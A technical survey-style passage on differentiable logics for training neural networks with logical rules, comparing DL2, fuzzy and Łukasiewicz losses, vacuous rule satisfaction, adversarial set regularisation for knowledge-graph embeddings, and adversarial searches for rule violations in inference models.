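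In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) compared DL2 with fuzzy logics on image classifiers. One rule encoded similarities between classes, for example that a network that detects signs of a car should rate "truck" above "dog". On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network satisfied this rule on 48.7% of images after ordinary training and 52.2% after training with DL2. Training with the Łukasiewicz implication, which is the hinge in another notation, raised the figure to 87.8%. On a traffic-sign task designed to test how the logics handle "and", DL2 and the fuzzy logics performed similarly, with satisfaction between 74.2% and 78.4%.

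The gap on CIFAR-10 may be due more to tuning than to logic. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan tried 15 values of λ, the weight on the rule, for each loss, and chose 0.4 for DL2 and 6 for the Łukasiewicz implication. They think a poor choice of λ is the most likely reason for DL2's result, and warn that a bad weight can make losses that should do badly outperform losses that should do well. The best weight after a short training run was not always the best after a long one, so finding it takes a lot of compute.

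Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan measured satisfaction only on ordinary images. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, checked more thoroughly. They used minimax training, adding the worst violation found near each training image to the data loss. The main rule was that a digit classifier must keep the correct label when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. After training, they used projected gradient search to look for a violation near each test image, then used a formal verifier to try to prove, for a random subset of images, that no violation existed.

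| Logic used in training | Search found no violation | Verifier proved there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Four fuzzy logics | 92.3% to 94.7% | 0% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | 67.7% | 46.0% |

For the fuzzy logics, the verifier left at most 0.5% of cases undecided, so a violation existed near almost every image, and the search had missed nearly all of them. Flat losses are a plausible cause. If the loss has no gradient where the network satisfies the rule, the search fails in both training and testing, and the network is never trained on the violations the search misses.

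Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues propose a new logic, Quantitative Linear Logic, which uses smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum on an unbounded scale so that every atom always receives some gradient. They could not separate the effects of the scale and the smoothing, and they describe their experiments as purely demonstrative. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points for both DL2 and the new logic, while the fuzzy logics stayed at 0% in every run.

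### Obeying a rule without using it

All five losses lower the score of "a feline is an animal", even though it is true. A violation does not show which atom is wrong, so each loss's formula determines how the correction is split between the rule's body and head.

Van Krieken and colleagues explain the choice with the rule that all ravens are black. Suppose a model labels an object as a raven and as not black. We could change the colour label, change the raven label, change both, or accept an exception. The hinge changes both equally. But the world contains far more non-black things than ravens, so changing the raven label is usually right. Lowering the body of the rule, here the raven score, is therefore the best guess for many common-sense rules.

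The digit experiment measured how often each kind of correction, lowering a rule's body or raising its head, was right. Two random images are both zeros about 1% of the time, so lowering the body of "if both images show a zero" is right 99% of the time by chance. The product loss put 92% of its gradient into lowering bodies, and 99% of that was right. The Łukasiewicz loss split its gradient equally between body and head. 12% of the gradient that lowered bodies was right, compared with 86% of the gradient that raised heads.

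The hinge is active only when the body scores higher than the head, which tends to happen when there is good evidence for the body. That probably explains why lowering the body was so often wrong. However, the figures don't isolate the hinge's effect, because the Łukasiewicz version of "for all" passes on a gradient only when the model already satisfies nearly every case.

The Gödel implication avoids lowering the body by giving a gradient only to the head. If the body is false, raising the head spreads the error to another statement. In the digit experiment, only 11% of the gradient raised heads that were true, compared with about 10% for guessing.

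Correcting the wrong atom can make a model satisfy the rule vacuously. The simplest case is a model that gives every pair of entities the same score s between 0 and 1. For transitivity, the Gödel loss is max(0, s − s) = 0. The product loss is max(0, s² − s), which is also 0 because s² never exceeds s. The Łukasiewicz, log-product and DL2 losses are zero too, so there is no violation for the adversary to find.

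A link predictor can also reduce the loss by shrinking its embeddings. Halving every embedding in the DistMult example divides all three scores by four, which lowers the Gödel loss from 1.6 to 0.4 without changing how the model ranks the three statements. *Semi-Supervised Learning using Differentiable Reasoning*, a 2019 study of the same kind of loss, describes another degenerate solution, in which the model minimizes the loss for a single implication by rejecting the body and accepting the head for every object.

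On labelled inputs, the data loss rules out these solutions, because a model that scores everything alike cannot reproduce known facts. But on unlabelled inputs, where the penalty has most of its effect, the model can still satisfy a rule by rejecting its body. Li and colleagues note that without any labels, their symmetry and transitivity losses can push every prediction towards "neutral", which satisfies all their rules.

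Something similar happened to a lesser degree when training also used labels. After training with the rules, BERT called 84% of unlabelled caption pairs neutral, up from 60%. One rule says that if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. BERT's violations of it fell from 1.8% to 0.2% of all triples, mainly because the rule applied less often. Among triples where BERT accepted the body, violations fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that BERT accepted the body in about 3.6% of triples before and 0.4% after.

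The shift towards "neutral" may still have made predictions more accurate, because Li and colleagues had paired captions at random within a topic, and most such pairs are probably neutral. Accuracy on labelled test pairs did not fall, and for the two rules that begin with a neutral pair, violations fell sharply even among triples that met the rule's condition. But the caption pairs have no labels, so we cannot tell how much of the shift was correct.

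A better measurement would at least expose the problem. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) reports three numbers for the transitivity of a learned relation: the share of triples whose body is not zero, the average satisfaction on those triples alone, and the satisfaction of 100 random relations of the same shape. By these measures, none of its learned relations was meaningfully more transitive than the random ones.

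### A proposed remedy

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent vacuous satisfaction during training. They removed the labels from all images of the digit 6 and supplied a rule instead: if an image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise sixes, or vacuously, by not classifying an upside-down 6 as a 9. Ordinary training favours the vacuous solution because every labelled image trains the network to predict a digit other than 6.

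Their method rewrites the rule as "the body is false, or the head is true" and gives each option its own cost, which is a hinge as in DL2. Where DL2 multiplies the two costs, they take a weighted average:

cost = τ × (cost of rejecting the body) + (1 − τ) × (cost of accepting the head)

The weight τ starts at one half, and training adjusts it together with the network to lower the total loss. A separate variable sets the weight of the rule relative to the data loss, so there is no λ to tune by hand. In DL2, once the loss for rejecting the body reaches zero, the product is zero and training on the rule stops. With τ at one half, the weighted average stays positive because half of the head's loss remains. The network keeps learning to accept the head until τ reaches 1.

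The averaging also fixes a flaw in DL2. If A fails by 2 and B fails by 3, DL2 gives "A or B" a loss of 6, which is more than the loss of A alone, even though "A or B" is easier to satisfy. Once the weights in the new method have settled, a weaker constraint never has a higher loss than a stronger one.

On images of sixes, the difference was dramatic:

| Training | Overall accuracy | Rule satisfied | Body rejected | Head accepted |
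|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

DL2 more than tripled satisfaction of the rule, but the network still recognised no sixes. Four other existing methods also left head acceptance at zero. The new method came close to the accuracy of a network trained with all the labels. When Li, Liu and colleagues tested the same networks on digits from a different collection, the one trained with the new method still accepted the head in 75.2% of cases, while those trained with the other methods never did.

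The method still allows vacuous solutions. By the paper's theorem, once the weights have settled, the loss for "A or B" equals the smaller of the two losses. A network that rejects every rule body therefore reaches zero loss, as does one that gives everything the same score. The method does change the route training takes. The head has to improve before τ shifts all the weight to the body, so success depends on which happens first.

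The cat example shows how the method can go wrong, because the weights favor the smallest change in score whether or not it is the correct one. With a threshold of 0.5, the three ways to satisfy the rule require changes of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Equal weights give an average of 0.3, and all three atoms receive the same gradient. If the weights settle before the scores change much, they end up on the smallest change, which here is correctly raising the head. But if the head starts at 0.05, raising it requires a change of 0.45, and the smallest change is to lower the score of "a feline is an animal", even though that statement is true.

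The other experiments give only indirect evidence. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested handwritten formulas, CIFAR-100 images and shortest paths in graphs. They improved both accuracy and satisfaction on all three, but reported how the network satisfied the rule only for the digit task. The shortest-path task, which is the closest to transitivity, requires that distances are symmetric and that a detour through a third point is never shorter. A network that predicts the same distance for every pair satisfies both rules. The method raised satisfaction from 43.9% to 69.0% and reduced the mean squared error from 8.90 to 7.09, so it did not simply push the predictions toward a single value. DL2 reached 65.3% satisfaction but increased the error to 14.21.

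They also did not combine the method with an adversary. They describe the weights as learning how each data point can satisfy the rule, and they applied the rules to fixed sets of training data, which gives the weights many passes to settle. An adversary supplies new inputs after every update, so weights specific to an input would have to start again each time. Sharing weights across inputs would not allow a different correction for each violation.

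## Searching for violations among embeddings

Adversarial Set Regularisation, a 2017 method by Minervini and colleagues, finds violations to train on by searching among embeddings instead of among the entities of the knowledge graph. For a few simple rules, it can skip the search because algebra gives the worst violation directly.

The adversary skips the link predictor's encoding layer, which looks up embeddings, and feeds its own vectors directly to the scoring layer. To search for a violation of transitivity, it needs three vectors, h₁, h₂ and h₃, which need not be the embeddings of cat, feline, animal or anything else in the graph.

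### Why vectors are easier to search than entities

Searching over entities is combinatorial because entities are discrete. Their embeddings are vectors, which can change by small amounts, and the gradient gives the small change that raises the inconsistency loss fastest.

The cost also stops depending on the size of the graph. With embeddings of 100 numbers, the search for a transitivity violation adjusts 300 numbers, and each step scores three atoms. A graph with a thousand times as many entities would have a billion times as many possible assignments, but a search step would cost the same. (The data loss still takes longer to compute on a larger graph.)

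Searching among vectors can also cover every entity at once. Training keeps all entity embeddings inside a fixed region, and the adversary searches that whole region. If the largest inconsistency loss anywhere in the region is zero, no combination of entities breaks the rule, including entities added later.

The adversary's vectors are not parameters of the model, so the penalty changes only the relation vectors, such as the θ of is-a. Minervini and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the model has to learn how relations depend on each other instead of adjusting particular entities. Earlier methods also changed the embeddings of the entities they sampled, which the paper argues can generalise poorly to rarely sampled entities. Using the adversary's vectors also removes one of the shortcuts described earlier, because halving every entity embedding no longer lowers the penalty, although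 shrinking the relation vectors still does.

The region needs a boundary. Without one, the adversary could double all its vectors and quadruple the violation, then double them again. Minervini and colleagues used two regions:

- On the unit cube, every number in a vector lies between 0 and 1.
- On the unit sphere, the squares of the numbers add up to 1, so every vector has length 1.

### One round of training

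Each round of Adversarial Set Regularisation goes as follows:

1. Draw one entity at random for each variable in the rule and copy its embedding. The copies form the first adversarial set.
2. Compute the gradient of the inconsistency loss with respect to the copies, and move them a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the copies back into the region. On the cube, this replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. On the sphere, it divides each vector by its length.
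4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Minervini and colleagues tried 1 and 10 repetitions.
5. Hold the adversarial set fixed and train the link predictor on the data loss plus λ times the inconsistency loss on that set. This again takes 1 or 10 gradient steps, and the entity embeddings also stay in the region.

The next round starts from new random entities. Minervini and colleagues ran 100 rounds.

Take the rule that a country contains its capital. Suppose the vectors have three positions, capital has θ_b = (0.8, −0.2, 0.5) and contains has θ_r = (0.3, 0.4, 0.6). The letters b and r stand for the relations in the rule's body and head. The table follows two search steps on the cube from an arbitrary start, with a large step size of 1 to keep it short:

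| | h₁ | h₂ | Score for capital | Score for contains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.40, 0.50, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.20, 0.60) | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.028 |
| Step 1 | (0.65, 0.38, 0.14) | (0.70, 0, 0.58) | 0.405 | 0.185 | 0.219 |
| Step 2 | (1, 0.38, 0.08) | (1, 0, 0.57) | 0.823 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

In the first position, *capital* has a weight 0.5 higher than *contains*, so the search raises both vectors' values there until they reach the edge of the cube. In the second position, *capital* has the lower weight, so the search lowers both values. Step 1 would have taken h₂ to −0.1 in that position, but the projection set it to 0.

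The released code, *Injecting Background Knowledge in Neural Models via Adversarial Set Regularisation* (Minervini, Demeester and colleagues, 2017), can search for a batch of adversarial sets at once. It combines their losses by taking the sum, mean, maximum or smooth maximum.

Step 5 holds the worst inputs fixed while updating the relation vectors, even though the update also changes which inputs are worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this for small updates. If the loss is smooth enough, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient at the worst input with that input held fixed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made projected gradient search the standard way to train robust image classifiers, relies on the same theorem. The paper acknowledges that real networks do not meet the theorem's exact conditions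 and that the search finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in its experiments.

The theorem also covers only one small update. If the model takes ten steps on the same adversarial set, another set may become worse before the tenth step.

### The exact worst case for an implication

For a rule with a single atom in its body, the worst case in DistMult has a simple formula. Let δ = θ_b − θ_r, the difference between the two relation vectors. The violation is the body score minus the head score:

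Σᵢ θ_b,ᵢ h₁ᵢ h₂ᵢ − Σᵢ θ_r,ᵢ h₁ᵢ h₂ᵢ = Σᵢ δᵢ h₁ᵢ h₂ᵢ

The adversary controls only the products h₁ᵢh₂ᵢ, and the region determines what values they can take.

On the cube, each product can be any number from 0 to 1, whatever the others are. The sum is largest when the product is 1 wherever δᵢ is positive and 0 everywhere else:

worst case on the cube = Σᵢ max(0, δᵢ)

On the sphere, the positions compete for a fixed total length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the products add up to at most 1, so the violation cannot exceed the largest absolute value in δ. The adversary reaches this limit by putting the full length of both vectors into that one position. If δᵢ is negative there, it gives the two vectors opposite signs, so that the product is −1:

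worst case on the sphere = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

In the example, δ = (0.5, −0.6, −0.1). The table also gives the results for the reversed rule, that whatever a country contains is its capital:

| Rule | δ | Cube | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital implies contains | (0.5, −0.6, −0.1) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| contains implies capital | (−0.5, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.6 |

The search in the previous table had therefore come within 0.005 of the true worst case after two steps.

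Reversing the rule changes the loss on the cube but not on the sphere, because the sphere contains −h whenever it contains h. Replacing h₁ with −h₁ reverses the sign of every DistMult score. So if contains outscores capital by 0.6 at some point on the sphere, capital outscores contains by the same amount when h₁ is negated. Relation vectors can therefore satisfy the rule on the whole sphere only if they also satisfy the reversed rule.

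We can see the effect by training on the penalty alone, changing both relation vectors equally until the loss is zero. On the cube, only the first position changes, and the vectors end up as (0.55, −0.2, 0.5) for capital and (0.55, 0.4, 0.6) for contains. The reversed rule still has a loss of 0.7, so the model still distinguishes the two relations. On the sphere, both vectors end up as (0.55, 0.1, 0.55), so every city in France scores as high for "capital of France" as it does for "in France".

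In practice the data loss pulls the vectors apart again, and the entities in a graph may occupy a part of the sphere where the rule can hold in one direction. But the two loss terms then push the vectors in opposite directions. On small artificial graphs, Minervini and colleagues got better predictions on the cube than on the sphere for every implication between two relations. On the sphere, training with the exact formula gave worse predictions than the approximate search, probably because the formula pushes the two relations together more effectively.

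### ComplEx

In ComplEx, each weight in a relation vector has a real part and an imaginary part, and the imaginary parts make the score depend on the order of subject and object.

On the sphere, the worst case is again the largest absolute value in δ, which for a complex number is the square root of (real part)² + (imaginary part)². It treats a rule and its reverse alike, just as in DistMult. On the cube, with δᴿ and δᴵ for the real and imaginary parts of δ, the worst case is:

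Σᵢ [ max(0, δᵢᴿ) + max(δᵢᴿ, |δᵢᴵ|) ]

This is zero exactly when each real part of θ_b is at most the matching real part of θ_r and the matching imaginary parts are equal. The real parts encode the direction of the rule.

The same formulas cover two other kinds of rule. If the head swaps the arguments, as in "if X₁ is a parent of X₂, then X₂ is a child of X₁", the only change is that the imaginary parts of θ_r reverse sign. A symmetry rule also swaps the arguments, but uses the same relation on both sides. Its worst case is twice the sum of the absolute values of the imaginary parts on the cube, and twice the largest absolute value on the sphere. Training lowers it by shrinking the imaginary parts towards zero. In DistMult, the loss for symmetry is always zero.

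Once the condition on the relation vectors is known, the adversary is unnecessary. In *Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) kept ComplEx embeddings on the cube and penalised the model directly for breaking the condition on real and imaginary parts. They used a program to extract the rules from the training graph, and it extracted 535 from a Freebase graph with 14,951 entities. Each rule had a confidence level that set the size of its penalty.

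Ding and colleagues criticise Adversarial Set Regularisation for handling only strict rules. In their own method, a rule's confidence level only multiplies its penalty, so Adversarial Set Regularisation could achieve the same effect by giving each rule its own λ. Neither method lets a rule hold for only some entities. A condition on relation vectors alone applies to every entity, a problem that Kim and Kim (2026) call over-generalisation in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*.

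### Lifted rule injection

A year before the adversary appeared, Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2016) derived the formula for the cube in a different way, in *Lifted Rule Injection for Relation Embeddings*. Their model has one vector t for each pair of entities, such as (France, Paris), instead of one for each entity. A relation's score is the sum of its weights, each multiplied by the corresponding number in t.

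The obvious way to enforce an implication in this model is to add a loss term for every pair, which is slow on a large graph and guarantees nothing about pairs outside the training data. Demeester and colleagues replaced all these terms with a single upper bound:

1. Require every number in t to be at least 0, and divide t by the sum of its numbers. Then t is a weighted average of the unit vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and so on.
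2. The violation on t is the same weighted average of the violations on the unit vectors. On the unit vector for position i, the violation is θ_b,ᵢ − θ_r,ᵢ.
3. The hinge is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The hinge of an average is therefore at most the average of the hinges.
4. Adding up over all pairs, the total loss is at most a constant times Σᵢ max(0, θ_b,ᵢ − θ_r,ᵢ).

No pair appears in the last expression. The name comes from logic, where "lifted" reasoning handles a whole group of cases at once instead of one at a time.

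The result is the worst case for DistMult on the cube. Minervini and colleagues show that lifted rule injection is a special case of their method. If h₁ is the vector for the entity pair and h₂ is fixed at (1, 1, 1), DistMult becomes the model used in lifted rule injection. The product h₁ᵢh₂ᵢ can still take any value from 0 to 1, so the worst case stays the same. Demeester and colleagues also added a margin of 0.01 inside each hinge, which keeps the gradient from vanishing before the inequality holds.

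The rules add little to the training time. On a single processor core, one pass through the data took 6.33 seconds without rules, 6.76 seconds with 36 rules and 6.97 seconds with 427.

Demeester and colleagues also checked whether the trained model kept the direction of its rules. They took phrases from *New York Times* articles as relations and used WordNet to find implications between them, for example that a father is a parent. For each rule they computed two average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The head's average score on pairs known to satisfy the body should be high. The body's average score on pairs known to satisfy the head should be lower, unless the two relations mean the same thing.

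| Rule | Head on known body pairs, without → with rules | Body on known head pairs, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| father implies parent | 0.72 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.00 |
| daily implies newspaper | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.86 → 0.79 |
| ambassador implies diplomat | 0.93 → 0.31 | 0.84 → 0.05 |
| Average of 36 rules | 0.74 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.28 |

Without rules, the model learned that fathers and parents are related but got the direction backwards. With rules, it got the direction right, and it barely separated "daily" from "newspaper", which the articles use almost interchangeably. The ambassador rule kept its direction, but both scores fell sharply. The training compares scores within a relation, so their absolute size means little, but the rule was not meant to lower the score for correct conclusions from 0.93 to 0.31.

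All of this depends on vectors without negative numbers. In Demeester and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose slightly with this restriction, although they had expected it to hurt the model. *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* (2018) also reports that making entity embeddings non-negative did not reduce performance on two standard graphs.

### Rules without a formula

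An exact formula always gives the worst case, and it replaces the inner search, so there is no step size or number of steps to set. Minervini and colleagues found that training with formulas on artificial graphs took about a fifth as long as training with the search. On a real graph, the two versions gave similar results.

They derived formulas for symmetry, implication, and implication with swapped arguments, in both DistMult and ComplEx. They derived none for transitivity or any other rule with two atoms in its body, so the method still has to search for violations of those rules.

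A small case shows why transitivity is harder. Suppose a DistMult relation has the weights θ = (3, 2, 1) and the vectors lie on the cube. With the Gödel loss, the adversary wants h₁ and h₃ to score high with the middle vector h₂ but low with each other. Since all the weights are positive, the best middle vector is (1, 1, 1). The other two vectors should then use different positions, so that the head scores 0. The loss equals the smaller of the two body scores, so the best outcome is to divide the weights into two groups with the same sum. Here 3 = 2 + 1, which gives:

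- h₁ = (1, 0, 0) and h₃ = (0, 1, 1)
- score of h₁ with h₂ = 3
- score of h₂ with h₃ = 2 + 1 = 3
- score of h₁ with h₃ = 0
- loss = 3 − 0 = 3

For an implication, the adversary could choose each position separately, but here the best choice in one position depends on all the others. Solving the problem exactly for a hundred weights would also determine whether they can be divided into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. A formula as simple as the ones for implications is therefore very unlikely.

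Any single non-zero weight also produces a violation somewhere in the cube. If the weight is 1, setting that position to 0.5 in h₁ and h₃ and to 1 in h₂ gives two body scores of 0.5 and a head score of 0.25. Only a relation vector of zeros satisfies transitivity everywhere on the cube, so with this model the penalty always conflicts with the facts.

### How the search can miss the worst violation

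Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than the true maximum. The transitivity example has one at h₁ = (⅓, 1, 0), h₂ = (1, 1, 1) and h₃ = (⅔, 0, 1). Both body scores are 3 and the head score is ⅔, so the loss is 2.33. Every small change to the three vectors lowers the loss, so a search that reaches this point will not find the higher loss of 3.

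The usual remedy is to search from several starting points. For image classifiers, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports 100,000 searches around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points with nearly the same loss, so a single search was almost as good as many. It is unclear whether this holds for rules, because the image searches covered a small box around one image, while the adversary here searches the whole region for two or three vectors at once.

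A search can also fail to start, since the loss is flat wherever the model satisfies the rule. In the capital example, this happens at h₁ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.3) and h₂ = (0.3, 0.7, 0.5), where the body scores 0.32 less than the head. Removing the hinge during the search or using a large enough margin fixes this case. The released code has a setting for the adversary's margin.

Neither helps if both starting vectors have a 0 in the first position, which can easily happen because the projection onto the cube produces exact zeros. The gradient for h₁ in that position is δ₁ times the number in h₂, which is 0, and the gradient for h₂ is 0 for the same reason. The search therefore leaves both vectors at 0 in the first position, which is the only one where capital has a higher weight than contains.

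*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a model with one parameter, θ, to show how a failed search can stall training. The loss is max(0, θx)², and the adversary chooses x between −1 and 1. If θ = 1, the worst input is x = 1, where the gradient for θ is 2 and training lowers θ. But the loss is flat in x at x = 0, so a search may stop there. The gradient for θ is also zero at that point, so training leaves θ unchanged even though the worst-case loss is 1.

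A single bad search does less harm in Adversarial Set Regularisation, because every round starts from new entities. But its searches can be very short. In the iterative experiments on artificial graphs, the adversary took one step per round and the model took ten. One step in the capital example raised the loss from 0.028 to 0.219, less than half of the true worst case. In those graph experiments, the model often trained on violations only somewhat larger than random ones.

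### Vectors that belong to no entity

Even with a perfect search, the vector with the worst violation may not be close to any entity's embedding. A graph with 40,943 entities occupies only that many points in a space of perhaps a hundred dimensions, leaving almost all of it empty.

The worst case for the capital rule uses h₁ = h₂ = (1, 0, 0). Suppose no entity has a number above 0.3 in the first position. The largest violation among actual entities is then at most 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, but the penalty is 0.5, at least eleven times as large. Training will change the model's relation vectors to correct a violation that could not appear in the answer to any question about the graph, and those changes may make the model lose facts it had stored correctly.

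Starting the search from the embeddings of real entities helps only a little, because the search then moves away from them. In the capital example, two steps moved the first position of both vectors to the edge of the cube. The code released by Minervini and colleagues can also compute the loss on a sample of real entities, which would show how large the gap is. The paper does not report this comparison.

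The problem is worse with sentences. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a region around a sentence's embedding correspond to any valid sentence, which Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the embedding gap. There is also no general way to turn a vector back into text, so a person cannot read the violation and judge whether it matters. When Minervini and Riedel applied the method to natural language inference in 2018, they stopped searching among vectors and went back to a combinatorial search, this time over sentences.

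## Searching for violations among real inputs

A search among real inputs produces violations that a person can read and check. Researchers have run such searches by editing sentences, by following gradients through images and sensor readings, and by giving the problem to a solver that covers every input in a region at once. The methods differ most in how much we learn when they find nothing:

| Search | What goes in | What comes out | What a failed search proves |
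|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | Sentences, a list of permitted edits and a rule | Sentences on which the model breaks the rule | The edits it tried produced no violation |
| Projected gradient search | A starting input, an allowed region and a rule | A point in the region that breaks the rule | The paths it followed reached no violation |
| Exact solver | The network's weights, a region and a rule | A violation, a proof that none exists, or no answer in time | No violation exists in the region, provided the solver finished |

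### Editing sentences

Minervini and Riedel used five rules for natural language inference:

| Body | Head | In words |
|---|---|---|
| (always true) | entails(X₁, X₁) | Every sentence entails itself |
| contradicts(X₁, X₂) | contradicts(X₂, X₁) | Contradiction works both ways |
| entails(X₁, X₂) | not contradicts(X₂, X₁) | A sentence does not contradict one that entails it |
| neutral(X₁, X₂) | not contradicts(X₂, X₁) | A sentence does not contradict one that is neutral towards it |
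| entails(X₁, X₂) and entails(X₂, X₃) | entails(X₁, X₃) | Entailment is transitive |

A pair has exactly one label, so the two rules with a negated head follow from the symmetry of contradiction. They still contribute to the loss because they involve the probabilities of "entailment" and "neutral", which the symmetry rule leaves out. The models violated even the rule that every sentence entails itself. cBiLSTM did so for 23.76% of the sentences in SNLI's training set, ESIM for 1.00% and DAM for 0.09%.

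Sentences cannot change by small amounts, so the adversary cannot simply follow a gradient. Trying everything is impractical too. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, replacing one word in a set of three eight-word sentences gives about 240,000 candidates, most of them nonsense. Minervini and Riedel therefore search locally:

1. Sample starting sentences from the training set or from a language model.
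2. Make one small edit. The options are to change a word, remove a subtree from a sentence's parse tree, or insert a subtree from another sentence. A parse tree divides a sentence into nested phrases, so a subtree is a unit such as "in the water".
3. Discard the result if a language model finds it implausible.
4. Prefer edits that raise the inconsistency loss.

Minervini and Riedel measure plausibility by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model typically gives each word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Their text says that perplexity must stay below a threshold, but their formula appears to have its sign reversed. It requires the log-probability of the sentences to be at most a threshold, which would keep implausible sentences and discard plausible ones. For example, an eight-word sentence with a perplexity of 50 has a log-probability of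 about −31, and one with a perplexity of 500 has a log-probability of about −50, so a threshold of −40 would admit only the less plausible one.

One of their searches looked for a violation of transitivity by DAM. It ended with these sentences:

- X₁: "A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman."
- X₂: "A male is getting a drink of water."
- X₃: "A man is getting a drink of water."

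Before the last edit, X₃ was identical to X₂ and the loss was 0.00. Changing "male" to "man" raised the loss to 0.94. DAM gave a probability of 0.96 to X₁ entailing X₂ and 0.93 to X₂ entailing X₃, but it gave 0.97 to a label other than entailment for the pair X₁ and X₃.

DAM was right to reject the head, because a boy is not a man. Its mistake was predicting that X₂ entails X₃, since a male may be a boy. The Gödel loss lowers the score of the weaker body atom and raises the score of the head. Here the weaker atom is the mistaken prediction, so lowering its score is correct, but raising the head's score trains DAM to conclude that a man is drinking from the fact that a boy is.

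The language model removes ungrammatical sentences more reliably than strange ones. In another search, "A school is hosting an event" became "A dog is hosting an event", which is fluent but odd. The rules apply to odd sentences too, so the violation is genuine, but training on it may not help much with the sentences people write.

During training, Minervini and Riedel ran a new search for every small batch of labelled pairs. To build test sets, they scored every pair in SNLI's test set in both orders, without editing any sentences, and kept the 100, 500 or 1,000 most inconsistent pairs. This search finds the worst pair in the test set because it checks all of them, but it doesn't show whether the model is consistent on other sentences.

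### Keeping the correct label known

Minervini and Riedel's rules hold for all sentences, so their edits can change a sentence's meaning. Attacks that test whether a model's answer is correct also need to know the correct label after the edit, and they usually assume that a small edit doesn't change the label. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption fails badly for logical puzzles.

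A soft theorem prover is a language model that decides whether a statement follows from facts and rules written in English. Suppose a puzzle contains the fact "Mark is smart" and the rules "If Mark is smart then John is tall" and "Tall people are nice". It follows that John is nice. Changing the fact to "Mark is intelligent" barely alters the English, but the rule about Mark no longer applies. In these puzzles, any statement that the facts and rules do not prove counts as false, so the correct answer for "John is nice" changes from true to false.

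Gaskell and colleagues' system, LAVA, combines three edits:

- It can negate the query, which flips the label.
- It can replace a fact with a rule that has the fact as its head and other facts from the puzzle as its body. This keeps the label if those other facts remain.
- It can delete a fact or a rule, which may or may not change the label.

Each puzzle comes from a logic program, and LAVA makes the same edits to the program as to the English. The symbolic solver ProbLog then computes the new label. The solver fails on fewer than 2% of the edited puzzles, and LAVA counts those as unsuccessful attacks.

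The adversary is itself a neural network that takes the puzzle as input and assigns a probability to each possible edit. It learns by trial and error which edits raise the target model's loss, using only the target's output probabilities. Gaskell and colleagues allowed at most three deletions and three replacements per puzzle. With more edits, the target might answer wrongly only because the puzzle no longer resembled the training data.

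In one puzzle, the query was "Dave is not big" and one of the facts was "Dave is big". LAVA changed the query to "Dave is big" and replaced the fact with "If Fiona is round and Charlie is furry then Dave is big". It also deleted the facts that Fiona is round and that Charlie is furry. Nothing now proved that Dave was big, so the correct answer was false, but the target model answered true. Another edit added a rule with "Dave is big" among its conditions, and Gaskell and colleagues found that this kind of edit often misled the target.

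They compared LAVA with two standard attacks that replace words with synonyms. The target had answered 99.3% of the original puzzles correctly.

| Attack | Apparent success | Success with recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84% | 10.1% |
| HotFlip | 81% | 21.5% |
| LAVA's edits, chosen at random | – | 10.4% |
| LAVA | – | 28.6% |

In most of the standard attacks' apparent successes, the attack had changed the puzzle's correct answer and the target model had changed its answer to match. Training on those examples with the old labels would have taught the model to reason badly. LAVA outperformed random edits, which shows that learning where to search helped. With 16 attempts per puzzle, LAVA succeeded nearly half the time.

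Gaskell and colleagues then trained the target on the edited puzzles as well as the originals. Its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 96.9% on the edited puzzles and from 99.3% to 99.7% on the originals. They do not report a new search against the retrained model, so other weaknesses may remain. LAVA also needs a logic program behind every sentence, which ordinary text lacks.

### Following gradients through real inputs

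Images and sensor readings can change by small amounts, so an adversary can search them directly with gradients. DL2, whose translation of rules into losses appeared earlier, trains networks this way. Fischer and colleagues want the rule to hold for every input z that the adversary may choose, around as many data points x as possible. They split the problem in two:

1. The adversary changes z to minimise the loss of the rule's negation.
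2. The optimiser holds z fixed and changes the network's weights to minimise the loss of the rule itself, together with the data loss.

The adversary's loss therefore reaches zero exactly when z breaks the rule.

Minimising the loss of the negation differs from maximising the loss of the rule. In the earlier capital-rule example, one search could not start because the body scored 0.32 less than the head, which left the inconsistency loss flat at zero. The negated rule, "the head scores less than the body", has a loss of 0.32 at that point, which gradient descent can reduce. However, once the body outscores the head by any amount, the loss of the negation is also flat at zero, so the search can stop at a small violation when a much larger one exists.

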